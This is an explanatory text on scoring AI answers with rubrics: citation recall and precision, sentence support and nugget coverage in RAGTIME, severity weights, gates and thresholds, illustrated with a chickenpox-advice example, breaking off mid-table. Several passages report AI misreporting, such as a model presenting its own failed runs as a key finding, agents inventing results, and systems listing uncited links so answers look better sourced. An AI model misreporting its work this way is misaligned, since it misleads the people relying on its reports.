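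Gao and colleagues found that answers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well their sources support them. In their experiment, ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions either from memory or after reading Wikipedia passages. When it answered from memory, a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as when ChatGPT read the passages first (40.4%). But the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had read them first, so a reader could have verified much less of what it wrote from memory.

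### Citation recall and citation precision

The figures of 26.7% and 73.6% are for *citation recall*, one of two measures in ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited passages, read together ÷ all statements

citation precision = useful citations ÷ all citations

A statement with no citation counts as unsupported. A citation is useful if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement.

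Suppose an answer says that Harrison was 25 when his album came out and cites three passages. One gives his date of birth, one gives the album's release date, and one is about the Beatles' films. Together they support the statement, so its recall is 1. Neither date is enough alone, but removing either one leaves the statement unsupported, so both citations are useful. Removing the passage about films changes nothing, so that citation is irrelevant, and precision is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

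The definition allows some redundancy. If two passages each support the whole statement, both are useful, because readers may want more than one source for an important claim such as medical advice. The definition treats a passage that supports only part of the statement less fairly, counting it as irrelevant whenever the other passages are enough to support the whole statement.

An answer can have good citation scores and still be poor. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could copy the top search result and cite it, which would earn almost perfect scores on both citation measures. ALCE therefore also measures correctness and fluency.

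### Scoring a report sentence by sentence

ARGUE, the framework that Mayfield and colleagues propose, combines citations with required facts. It is meant for reports based on a fixed collection of documents. For each nugget question, assessors link the accepted answers to the documents that contain them. A judge then takes the report one sentence at a time and works through up to eight yes-or-no questions, which amount to the following:

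| Question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the sentence have a citation? | If not, go to question 5. |
| 2. Is the cited document relevant to the request? | If not, the sentence can't earn credit for a nugget. |
| 3. Does the document support the sentence? | If not, penalize it. |
| 4. Does the sentence correctly answer a nugget question? | If so, reward it. If not, ignore it. |
| 5. Does the sentence say that some information is missing? | If not, go to question 7. |
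| 6. Do the nuggets record that gap? | If so, reward the sentence. If not, penalize it. |
| 7. Does the sentence need a citation? | If not, ignore it. |
| 8. Is this the first time the claim appears? | If so, penalize the sentence. If not, ignore it. |

Questions 5 and 6 cover statements that the collection lacks some information. If a request is for a film's budget and no document gives one, an assessor can write a nugget whose correct answer is that the collection doesn't include it. A report earns credit for saying so, but loses credit if it says information is missing when the collection contains it.

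In the software that Walden and colleagues built, a model judges whether a document supports a sentence, whether the sentence answers a nugget, whether it needs a citation and whether its claim is new. The software can answer other questions by looking up the citations in the report's data and, if assessors have marked which documents are relevant, their marks.

The judgments produce two scores:

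precision = rewarded sentences ÷ (all sentences − ignored sentences)

recall = nuggets correctly reported with a supporting citation ÷ all nuggets

Mayfield and colleagues demonstrate this on a 16-sentence report for the Hollywood journalist who wants to know about *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame*:

| Sentences | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *Endgame*'s achievement "was officially announced in July 2019", with a citation | rewarded |
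| 2 | *Endgame*'s box-office revenue, with a citation | ignored, because no nugget covers it |
| 5 | Both films are among the highest-grossing in history | ignored, because it needs no citation |
| 4 | Marvel re-released *Endgame* with additional content | ignored as a repeated claim |

No sentence is penalized, so precision is 5 ÷ (16 − 11), or 1.00. The five rewarded sentences cover three of the five nuggets, because three of those sentences concern *Avatar*'s return to Chinese cinemas. Recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. The report omits the years in which *Avatar* first took the record and later regained it, which the journalist asked for.

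The perfect precision score depends on a generous reading. The report's fifth sentence is the first to mention that *Endgame* returned with new material, but the citation for this comes in the next sentence. A strict judge could penalize the fifth sentence under question 8, which would lower precision to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If neighboring sentences could share citations, as in *AstaBench*, the judge would have no reason to penalize it.

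These rules would be too strict for the parent's question. The chickenpox reference answer has five sentences and one citation. If every sentence needed a source, its precision would be 0.20, even though all its advice is sound. Under Mayfield and colleagues' approach, each evaluation has its own rule for which sentences are substantive enough to need a citation. In the rubric for the parent's question, that rule is a single evidence requirement.

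### RAGTIME 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to reports from competing systems. The systems had to answer detailed requests in English, using about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. One request came from an archaeologist who wanted theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. NIST's assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request and judged reports of up to 2,000 characters on 34 requests.

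RAGTIME uses three scores:

sentence support = sentences that every cited document fully supports on its own ÷ all sentences

nugget coverage = nuggets conveyed by a supported sentence ÷ all nuggets

F1 = 2 × support × coverage ÷ (support + coverage)

Under the coverage rule, a nugget counts only if the sentence that conveys it is fully supported by its citations. Answer A conveys all four required facts but would cover none of them under this rule. AutoNuggetizer would give it credit for all four.

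Scoring support required 25,032 comparisons of a sentence with a cited document, but human assessors made only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, made the other 7,961. On a balanced sample of 1,000 comparisons that assessors had also judged, the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814, so it disagreed with them on nearly one in five. The organizers disagreed with the assessors about as often when they checked a small sample of the assessors' judgments.

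Three runs from the multilingual task show the range at the top:

| Run | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest support (Human Language Technology Center of Excellence) | 0.643 | 0.178 | 0.127 |
| Highest coverage (NC State University) | 0.312 | 0.232 | 0.116 |
| Highest F1 (the organizers' own baseline) | 0.550 | 0.227 | 0.145 |

No run scored highest on both support and coverage. Even in the best-supported reports, a third of the sentences failed the support check, and every run covered less than a quarter of the nuggets.

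The F1 values look too low. A support of 0.550 and a coverage of 0.227 give an F1 of 0.32, more than twice the published 0.145. Averaging over requests can explain a small difference, but not one this large. The calculation may have left out the factor of 2 in the F1 formula, which would halve every run's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

The model's verdicts may also have lowered the support scores. Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores as if all the missing comparisons had failed, and the ranking barely changed (tau 0.91). It changed much more when they assumed that all had passed (tau 0.48). They conclude that the model was very strict. But its precision and recall were nearly equal on the validation sample, which suggests that it was about as strict as people. The missing comparisons may actually have been worse than average.

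The overview concludes that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, but the automatic scores fit that conclusion better than the human ones. Auto-ARGUE, with a Llama 3 model as judge, gave the best-supported run 0.934 for support, while the assessors gave it 0.643. Its ranking of the runs on support agreed fairly well with theirs (tau of 0.66), but a developer relying on its scores would think far more sentences had good sources than the assessors did.

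One run in the English-only task confirms that reports can have citations that support their sentences and still miss nearly all the required facts. Auto-ARGUE gave the run 0.971 for sentence support, the highest of any run on short reports, but only 0.009 for nugget coverage. The assessors gave it 0.475 for sentence support and zero for nugget coverage.

### Sentences that combine two sources

RAGTIME's most debatable rule is that every cited document must support the whole sentence on its own. An answer might say, "Paracetamol will ease her discomfort, and the dose for her age is 5 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid," and properly cite the NHS page on chickenpox for the first half and the page on paracetamol for the second. The sentence would fail because neither page supports all of it. Splitting it into two sentences, each with its own citation, would turn one failure into two passes without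 telling the parent anything new.

The rule has practical advantages. A partial verdict doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support, so two partial verdicts don't show whether the documents together support the whole sentence. RAGTIME also assigned documents to assessors by language. If a sentence cites a Chinese article and an Arabic one, the track may have no assessor who can read both.

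Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, criticize the rule for favoring short, unnatural sentences that make a single claim. They split each sentence into *subclaims*, like the atomic facts in FActScore, and check each one against the sentence's citations. Their ranking of the RAGTIME runs by this method had a tau of 0.79 with the human ranking on support, compared with 0.66 for Auto-ARGUE.

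Part of that gain may come from a better judge. Martin and colleagues used Qwen3.5, which is newer than the Llama 3 judge in RAGTIME. Their Auto-ARGUE figures for support and coverage match those that Lawrie and colleagues published with Llama 3, which suggests that Martin and colleagues compared the two methods with different judges.

Splitting sentences also doesn't help if a single fact depends on two sources. Harrison's age at the album's release is one subclaim, but it may take one document for his birthday and another for the release date. The judge has to read them together. The main options compare as follows:

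| Rule | Two facts, one source each | One fact worked out from two sources | One good source and one irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document must support the whole sentence | fails | fails | fails |
| All documents together must support the sentence | passes | passes | passes |
| At least one document must support each subclaim | passes | fails | passes |
| All documents together must support each subclaim | passes | passes | passes |

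For most rubrics, it is best to read the cited documents together and check separately for irrelevant citations, as in ALCE. This gives the judge more to read, which was a serious limitation in 2023, when Gao and colleagues could fit only a few 100-word passages into a model's input. It matters less for current models and short web pages. The human judges in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* used a similar rule, imagining all the cited pages merged into one and deciding whether that page would fully support the statement.

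The RAGTIME rule may also discourage systems from citing additional sources. The team with the best-supported run averaged almost exactly one citation per sentence. Central South University's team averaged more than three, and its runs scored between 0.04 and 0.13 on support. Its reports also covered few nuggets, so the rule probably isn't the only reason for those scores.

### How often cited sources fail to support AI answers

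The first AI search engines often wrote sentences that their citations did not fully support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that commercial systems wrote. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that the citation accuracy of deep research systems ranged from 40% to 80%. In Perplexity's deep research mode, the system's own sources did not support 97.5% of its statements. Some systems also listed many links that they never cited in the text, which made the answers look better supported than they were.

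Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, show where citations fail. They gave 14 models web search and research questions from a pool of 130, and then checked every citation in three ways. A program tested whether the link opened. A model judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and then whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. These are the results for five of the models:

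| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's claims lacked support on the linked page. A reader who clicked on a few links would still find real pages on the right topic and might reasonably trust the rest. Checking only whether links work or whether pages look relevant would miss most of the failures.

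When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

These rates are probably somewhat too pessimistic. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own, so a sentence could count as a failure even if it needed no source or the citation wasn't intended for it. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but don't report how often people agreed with it. Newer models have since replaced all five in the table, and they may cite more accurately.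 For every model, links worked more often than pages were relevant, and pages were relevant more often than they supported the claim, so this ordering is less likely to be an accident.

### Calculations, quotations, logs and assumptions

A source can support a claim without stating it. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy has a total running time of 558 minutes. Their source lists only the individual films, at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These add up to 558, so the source supports the claim, but a judge who searched for "558" would not find it.

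An evidence requirement for a calculation should require the answer to include its working. A rubric for a longer chickenpox answer might require it to "show how the maximum daily amount follows from the single dose". A good answer would state that four doses of 5 ml make 20 ml a day. The judge can then check the dose and the limit against the NHS page and use a program to do the multiplication. If the answer gave only the total, the judge could not tell whether a wrong total came from a misread page or bad arithmetic.

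Exact matching works well for quoted passages, because a program can search the source for the exact words. The judge still has to read the surrounding text, since "You can give ibuprofen" might come from a sentence that continues "only if a doctor tells you to". A criterion can therefore require a complete sentence from the source and, for a long document, a page number.

Logs are the right evidence for claims about what an AI agent did. If an agent writes "I checked the NHS page today", a record of its web requests can confirm this, but the page can't. Likewise, the evidence for "all the tests passed" is the output of the test program. The record should come from the software that ran the tool, because an agent that invents a result can also invent a description of it.

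Logs can also show where a citation went wrong. In a deep research system, one agent may search, another take notes and a third write the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares sentences with the material that earlier agents passed on. It uses different labels for sentences that this material doesn't fully support and supported sentences that lost their citation along the way. A reader of the final report would see an unsourced claim in both cases, but the developer needs to fix a different problem in each.

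An assumption needs no source, but the answer has to state it. The total for the film trilogy assumes theatrical editions. The advice to give 5 ml assumes that the parent has the 250 mg/5 ml liquid. Answer A states this assumption by specifying "the six-plus syrup", which a parent can compare with the label on the bottle. A suitable criterion would be "states which strength of liquid the dose is for", which the judge can check from the answer alone.

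## Scales, severities and the final score

Applying the chickenpox rubric produces seven verdicts, but a developer comparing systems usually wants one number. That number depends on how many levels each criterion has, what the weights represent and the rule for combining the verdicts.

### How many levels a criterion needs

A yes-or-no criterion needs only one boundary. R4 sets it at two urgent signs, so naming one sign earns no more than naming none. A three-level version could give 0 points for no signs, 2.5 for one and 5 for two or more. This partial credit makes sense because a parent who knows to watch for breathlessness is better off than one who knows no signs.

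Partial credit makes less sense when meeting half of a criterion is useless or dangerous. A judge who can mark P1 "partly met" may do so for a hedged recommendation, which should count in full. Criteria for serious dangers should therefore stay yes-or-no.

Each level also has to describe something the judge can find in the answer. If the levels are just labelled "poor", "adequate" and "excellent", each judge has to decide where the boundaries are. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a fixed set of levels with a clear description of each. They note that a model asked for a score from 1 to 5 may give almost everything a 3, and may return whole numbers even when asked for decimals.

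An author can get the same gradation from yes-or-no criteria. R4 could become "names at least one urgent sign" for 3 points and "names at least two" for another 2. The judge then makes two simple decisions, and the first sign can be worth more than the second.

Judges agree less often on longer scales, but most of their disagreements are small. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 synthetic chatbot conversations whose correct labels they had recorded. The model matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the types of scale on this evidence, because only one criterion was yes-or-no.

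A one-level miss also changes the score less than a wrong yes-or-no answer does. Suppose a judge using five levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, is right half the time, one level off 40% of the time and two levels off 10% of the time. The average error is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15. A yes-or-no judge with 87% accuracy has an average error of 0.13, which is only slightly lower.

Some researchers collect ratings on a multi-point scale and then reduce them to two categories. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, had a model rate the harmfulness of medical answers from 1 to 5, then counted 1 and 2 as safe and the rest as unsafe. These labels agreed with clinicians' labels on 88.8% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.73. With this cutoff, a judge's choice between two adjacent ratings affects the label only when the ratings are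 2 and 3.

### Importance, severity and likelihood

A weight can express how much a criterion contributes to a complete answer, how much harm a failure does, or how likely that harm is. In the chickenpox rubric, R1 has the most points of any required fact because the parent asked what to give. Leaving it out does little harm, since the child stays uncomfortable only until the parent looks elsewhere. Leaving out the urgent signs takes less away from the answer, but a parent might miss severe dehydration. Recommending aspirin is unlikely to cause Reye's syndrome, but the syndrome can be fatal.

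An author who wants a weight to reflect expected harm can multiply severity by likelihood. An error with a 1% chance of causing harm rated 100 then gets the same weight as an error certain to cause harm rated 1. Many people would reject equal weights if the rarer harm were a child's death, so it is better to record severity and likelihood separately before deciding on a weight.

The likelihood used to set a penalty should be the chance that someone who follows the answer comes to harm. How often systems make the error should not affect the penalty, because the final average already reflects it. If an author gave P2 a small penalty because models rarely recommend antibiotics for chickenpox, that rarity would reduce the error's effect on the score twice.

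Medicine distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes scales from the World Health Organization (WHO) and a US health agency that grade what happened to a patient. Dean and Barber's scale for medication errors instead grades potential harm when the outcome is unknown. Rubric graders nearly always have to grade potential harm, because they judge the answer before anyone has acted on it.

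### Weights and severity scales in use

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give the most detailed scale. PRBench is a benchmark of 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, written by 182 professionals with 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. The expert first chooses one of six bands and then a number within it, which is meant to make the weights more consistent:

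| Band | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the response does not adequately address the request |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Improves depth, accuracy or completeness, but an acceptable response could lack it |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | An optional detail |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in a response that is still generally valid |
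| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | An error that makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

One finance task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without a forced sale. A response earns 10 points for giving the correct liquidity ratio formula and 7 for naming at least two ways to adjust the timing of payments.

The positive bands measure importance, and the negative bands measure damage. The lowest band covers both a useless legal memo and advice that could injure someone, so a reader can't tell which of the two a weight of −10 penalizes.

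*MOREBENCH* (2025) uses the same six labels but assigns each one a single number, from −3 to +3. It tests how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, using 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. About 79% of the criteria are weighted +2 or +3, so within that majority the heaviest criteria count only one and a half times as much as the lightest. Fewer than 9% of all criteria have negative weights.

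ResearcherBench's criteria for AI research tools, which Rao and Callison-Burch reused, have weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding). The coverage score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The scale has no penalties.

Translation assessors usually start from the errors instead. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework, a reviewer marks each error in a translation and labels its severity. Penalties are commonly 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The largest penalty is therefore 25 times the smallest, compared with ten times in PRBench. MQM can score translations by penalties alone because reviewers can find omissions by checking against the source text. Advice has no source text, so a rubric has to list what the answer should contain.

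Clinical scales define their levels by patient outcomes, so the levels are easier to tell apart than "detrimental" and "critically detrimental". In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the WHO's five classes (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to rate the potential harm of wrong medical recommendations. Severe harm includes outcomes that require a life-saving intervention or cause major permanent loss of function.

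Omissions can do harm too. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) counts harm from what a medical AI system fails to recommend as well as from what it recommends, and includes a "do nothing" comparison to measure the harm of inaction. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarizes its results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A rubric that reserves its heavy weights for prohibited claims would underweight most of these errors. This is a good reason to give R2, the warning against aspirin, 8 points, even though omitting it doesn't make an answer false.

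### Turning the weights into a score

PRBench follows HealthBench in dividing the points an answer earns by the most it could earn:

score = (positive weights met − penalties triggered) ÷ all positive weights

The chickenpox rubric has 32 positive points and 14 points of possible penalties. The three answers score as follows:

| Answer | Positive points | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, no source) | 10 + 8 + 5 + 5 = 28 | 0 | 28 ÷ 32 = 0.875 |
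| B (recommends aspirin) | 10 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 24 | 10 | 14 ÷ 32 = 0.4375 |
| C (safe but thin) | 10 + 4 = 14 | 0 | 14 ÷ 32 = 0.4375 |

Answer A now ranks first, whereas word overlap ranked it last. But B, which could kill the child, ties with C, which is only incomplete. Nobody choosing these weights one at a time would have intended that tie. B loses 18 points under R2 and P1 together for recommending aspirin. C also loses 18: 8 for not mentioning aspirin, 5 for leaving out ibuprofen and 5 for leaving out the urgent signs.

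Penalties can push a score below zero. An answer that triggered P1 and P2 and met nothing else would score −14 ÷ 32, or −0.44. PRBench keeps negative scores for single responses, averages over all tasks and then raises a negative average to zero, so published results stay between 0 and 1. Autorubric, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch, raises each negative answer score to zero before averaging. If a system scores 0.90 on one question and −0.40 on another, its average is 0.25 under PRBench's method and 0.45 under Autorubric's. Autorubric's method also gives a harmful answer the same zero as a useless one.

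Akyürek and colleagues also propose a *min-normalized* score, which runs from the worst possible result to the best:

min-normalized score = (points earned + all possible penalties) ÷ (all positive weights + all possible penalties)

"Points earned" here means the total after subtracting penalties. Answer A gets (28 + 14) ÷ 46, or 0.91. B and C both get 28 ÷ 46, or 0.61. They still tie because the formula adds the same amount to every answer's points and divides every total by the same number.

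Min-normalization also works when a category contains only penalties, which would leave the ordinary formula with no positive points to divide by. This happens for some tasks in PRBench, which sorts its criteria into categories such as legal accuracy and handling of uncertainty. Min-normalized scores also don't depend on whether a criterion is phrased as a penalty or a reward. Rewriting P1 as a 10-point reward for not recommending aspirin would change the ordinary scores but not the min-normalized ones. An empty answer gets a min-normalized score of 30% for avoiding every mistake, just as it would under the ordinary formula if every penalty were rewritten as a reward.

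Normalizing can change how systems rank, although it never changes the order of two answers to the same question. Suppose one system earns 12 more points than its rival on the chickenpox question, and the rival earns 10 more on a question with 32 positive points and no penalties. Under the ordinary formula, the first system leads because its advantage of 12 ÷ 32 (0.38) is larger than the rival's 10 ÷ 32 (0.31). Under the normalized formula, the first system's advantage shrinks to 12 ÷ 46 (0.26) while the rival's stays at 0.31, so the rival leads.

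Length can also distort the total, because a longer response has more chances to meet criteria. *MOREBENCH* publishes a second score that divides a model's average score by its average response length in thousands of characters. A model that averages 60 points with 2,000-character responses therefore scores 30. This rewards efficiency but can penalize omissions too lightly. Dividing the chickenpox scores by the number of words would put Answer C only about 9% behind Answer A, although C omits both drug warnings and all the urgent signs.

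### Gates, thresholds and separate scores

A gate breaks the tie between B and C. The author adds a rule that any answer that triggers P1 scores zero, or that its score can't exceed some cap:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added up | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Min-normalized | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Zero if P1 is triggered | 0.875 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| At most 0.25 if P1 is triggered | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

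A larger penalty could have the same effect as a gate, but B earns 24 points before its penalty, so P1 would have to subtract more than 24 points to put B below an empty answer. PRBench's scale stops at 10. A fixed penalty also matters less as a rubric grows, while a gate has the same effect at any length. If the author added ten more 5-point facts and B conveyed them all, its score would rise to 64 ÷ 82, or 0.78, even though it still included the aspirin.

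Adding up points lets small improvements show in the score and prevents any single verdict from deciding everything. Gates make the result depend heavily on a few verdicts. Suppose a rubric has five gates and the judge wrongly triggers each one in 2% of safe answers. If these errors are independent, nearly 10% of safe answers will score zero. Gates also hide progress, since an answer that recommends aspirin gets zero whether the rest is excellent or worthless. They are therefore best kept for a few dangers that no other content could make up for, with a second check whenever one is triggered. Keeping the score from before the gate preserves information about the rest of the answer.

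A threshold sets how good the whole answer must be to be usable. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each model had about the same context as a new employee and made one attempt per task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

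In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Even if it had met every criterion on layout and method, its conclusion would still have been worthless. Hong and colleagues add that the items the models met may have been the easier ones.

Epoch's next test had the same outcome, with higher scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), people graded the work by hand against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but none of the six models met the standard on any task.

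Part of this gap is arithmetic. If a task has 15 criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it will meet all 15 only 5% of the time. At 0.95 per criterion, it will do so 46% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in practice, so actual pass rates should be somewhat higher, but the rate of perfect scores still stays near zero long after the average looks good. Epoch's choice of tasks also matters. Before the October results, it removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can pass them, models will pass few of the tasks that remain.

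The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, reports only how often AI work meets a threshold. Its main result is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark appeared. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This kind of figure is easy to interpret, but it treats work that narrowly misses the threshold the same as no work at all.

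A threshold on a rubric score can't be interpreted without a human comparison. When experts wrote high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas in *MOREBENCH*, their texts averaged only about 0.54 out of 1. A pass mark of 0.65 would have failed typical expert work there, but it would have passed unusable work at Epoch.

The remaining option is to report a separate score for each kind of criterion:

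| Answer | Required facts | Evidence | Prohibited claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 28 | 0 of 4 | none |
| B | 20 of 28 | 4 of 4 | recommends aspirin |
| C | 10 of 28 | 4 of 4 | none |

A developer can see immediately that A needs a source, B needs to be withdrawn and C needs more content. Shi and colleagues also keep scores separate when they fine-tune medical models, measuring capability on HealthBench and safety on another benchmark so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models overall on PRBench but did very well on following instructions.

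Separate scores don't settle which system is better when one states more of the required facts and the other makes fewer dangerous errors. Without a stated rule, each reader will decide differently. For advice that people may act on, it is probably best to publish the separate scores, fail any answer that contains one of the few worst errors, and add up points only to compare the answers that pass.

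### Whether weights change rankings

Weights can easily change the order of single answers. Here the same verdicts on the chickenpox answers go through four sets of weights, without a gate:

| Weights | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Original weights, no penalties | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| +1 or −1 for every criterion | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
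| −3 to +3, with the same band labels | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The last row converts each weight to the −3 to +3 scale by its label, so that "critically important" becomes +3. The dangerous answer now scores higher than the safe one, although no one has changed an opinion about any criterion. This happens because, on the coarser scale, P1 subtracts no more than R1 adds, and E1 counts for more relative to both.

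There is much less direct evidence on how weights affect model rankings. Lin and Demner-Fushman's work on vital and okay labels showed that scores become unstable when only one or two facts carry all the weight. Across hundreds of long rubrics, moderate changes in the weights should mostly average out, especially if systems that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others.

They will not average out if systems make different kinds of error. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm that medical answers do by omission separately from the harm they do by commission (by what they recommend). These are the averages for six models, with lower being better. The last two columns add the scores, first with equal weights and then with commission counted six times:

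| Model | Omission | Commission | Equal weights | Commission × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.33 | 3.73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 4.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.14 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 | 2.88 | 5.88 |

GPT-5.2 ranks fifth on omissions, third with equal weights and first when commission counts six times as much. The scoring of empty outputs matters just as much as the weighting. GPT-5.2 returned 18 empty outputs out of 125, and each received an omission score of 4. The study's registered plan would have excluded them, which lowers GPT-5.2's average omission harm to about 0.65, the lowest of the six models. Whether to exclude them depends on what the score is meant to measure. A blank reply gives the patient no help, but it may reflect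 a technical fault more than the model's medical judgment.

### Setting weights statistically

Having experts set the weights is expensive, and two experts may choose different ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes several alternatives, including giving every criterion the same weight and asking a language model to assign the weights. The paper's own method compares the importance of many pairs of criteria and calculates the weights that best fit those comparisons. It also checks the comparisons for consistency. If R1 matters twice as much as R3, and R3 matters twice as much as another criterion, then R1 should matter four times as much as that criterion. If the direct comparison gives a different ratio, the method revises the comparisons.

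Weights can also come from existing grades. RiceChem contains 1,240 student answers to college chemistry questions, each with a verdict on every criterion and a total score, but no weights. Rao and Callison-Burch used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' totals. These weights were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores on three of the four questions, so the assistants evidently added up fixed points. Where such a fit is poor, the graders may be using something like a gate, which no set of fixed weights can reproduce.

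*Item response theory*, from educational testing, estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives its simplest form, the Rasch model:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 0.5 probability of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a probability of 0.73. When the model is applied to a rubric, the AI systems are the test-takers and the criteria are the questions. A fuller version also estimates each criterion's *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. The best estimate of ability then weights each criterion by its discrimination, whereas the Rasch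 model weights them all equally.

Several papers from 2026 apply this theory to rubrics. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), for example, uses it to make judgments comparable across queries. The approach suits a leaderboard, but a criterion's discrimination doesn't measure the severity of the error it covers. If prohibited errors have little to do with general ability, as MA-Bench suggests, their criteria have low discrimination, and a purely statistical weighting could reduce the penalty for the errors that matter most.

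*Conformal weighting* uses yet another quantity, the judge's certainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, calculate it in four steps:

1. The judge decides each criterion six times, each time with a differently worded instruction that means the same thing. The majority verdict counts.
2. The method measures how far the average of the six verdicts, with "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, lies from the majority verdict. Unanimous verdicts give a distance of 0, and a split of four to two gives 0.33.
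3. It compares this distance with distances from about 2,000 earlier verdicts whose correct answers are known. The raw weight is roughly the share of those verdicts that were at least as far from the correct answer.
4. It divides the raw weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

A unanimous verdict gets a raw weight of 1. If a fifth of the earlier verdicts were at least 0.33 from the correct answer, a four-to-two split gets a raw weight of about 0.2, so it has about a fifth as much influence as a unanimous verdict.

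Pan and colleagues tested whether the weighted scores favored the answer that people preferred, using three judges and five benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by between 1.5 and 13.4 percentage points over equal weights:

| Benchmark (judge: DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Equal weights | Conformal weights |
|---|---|---|
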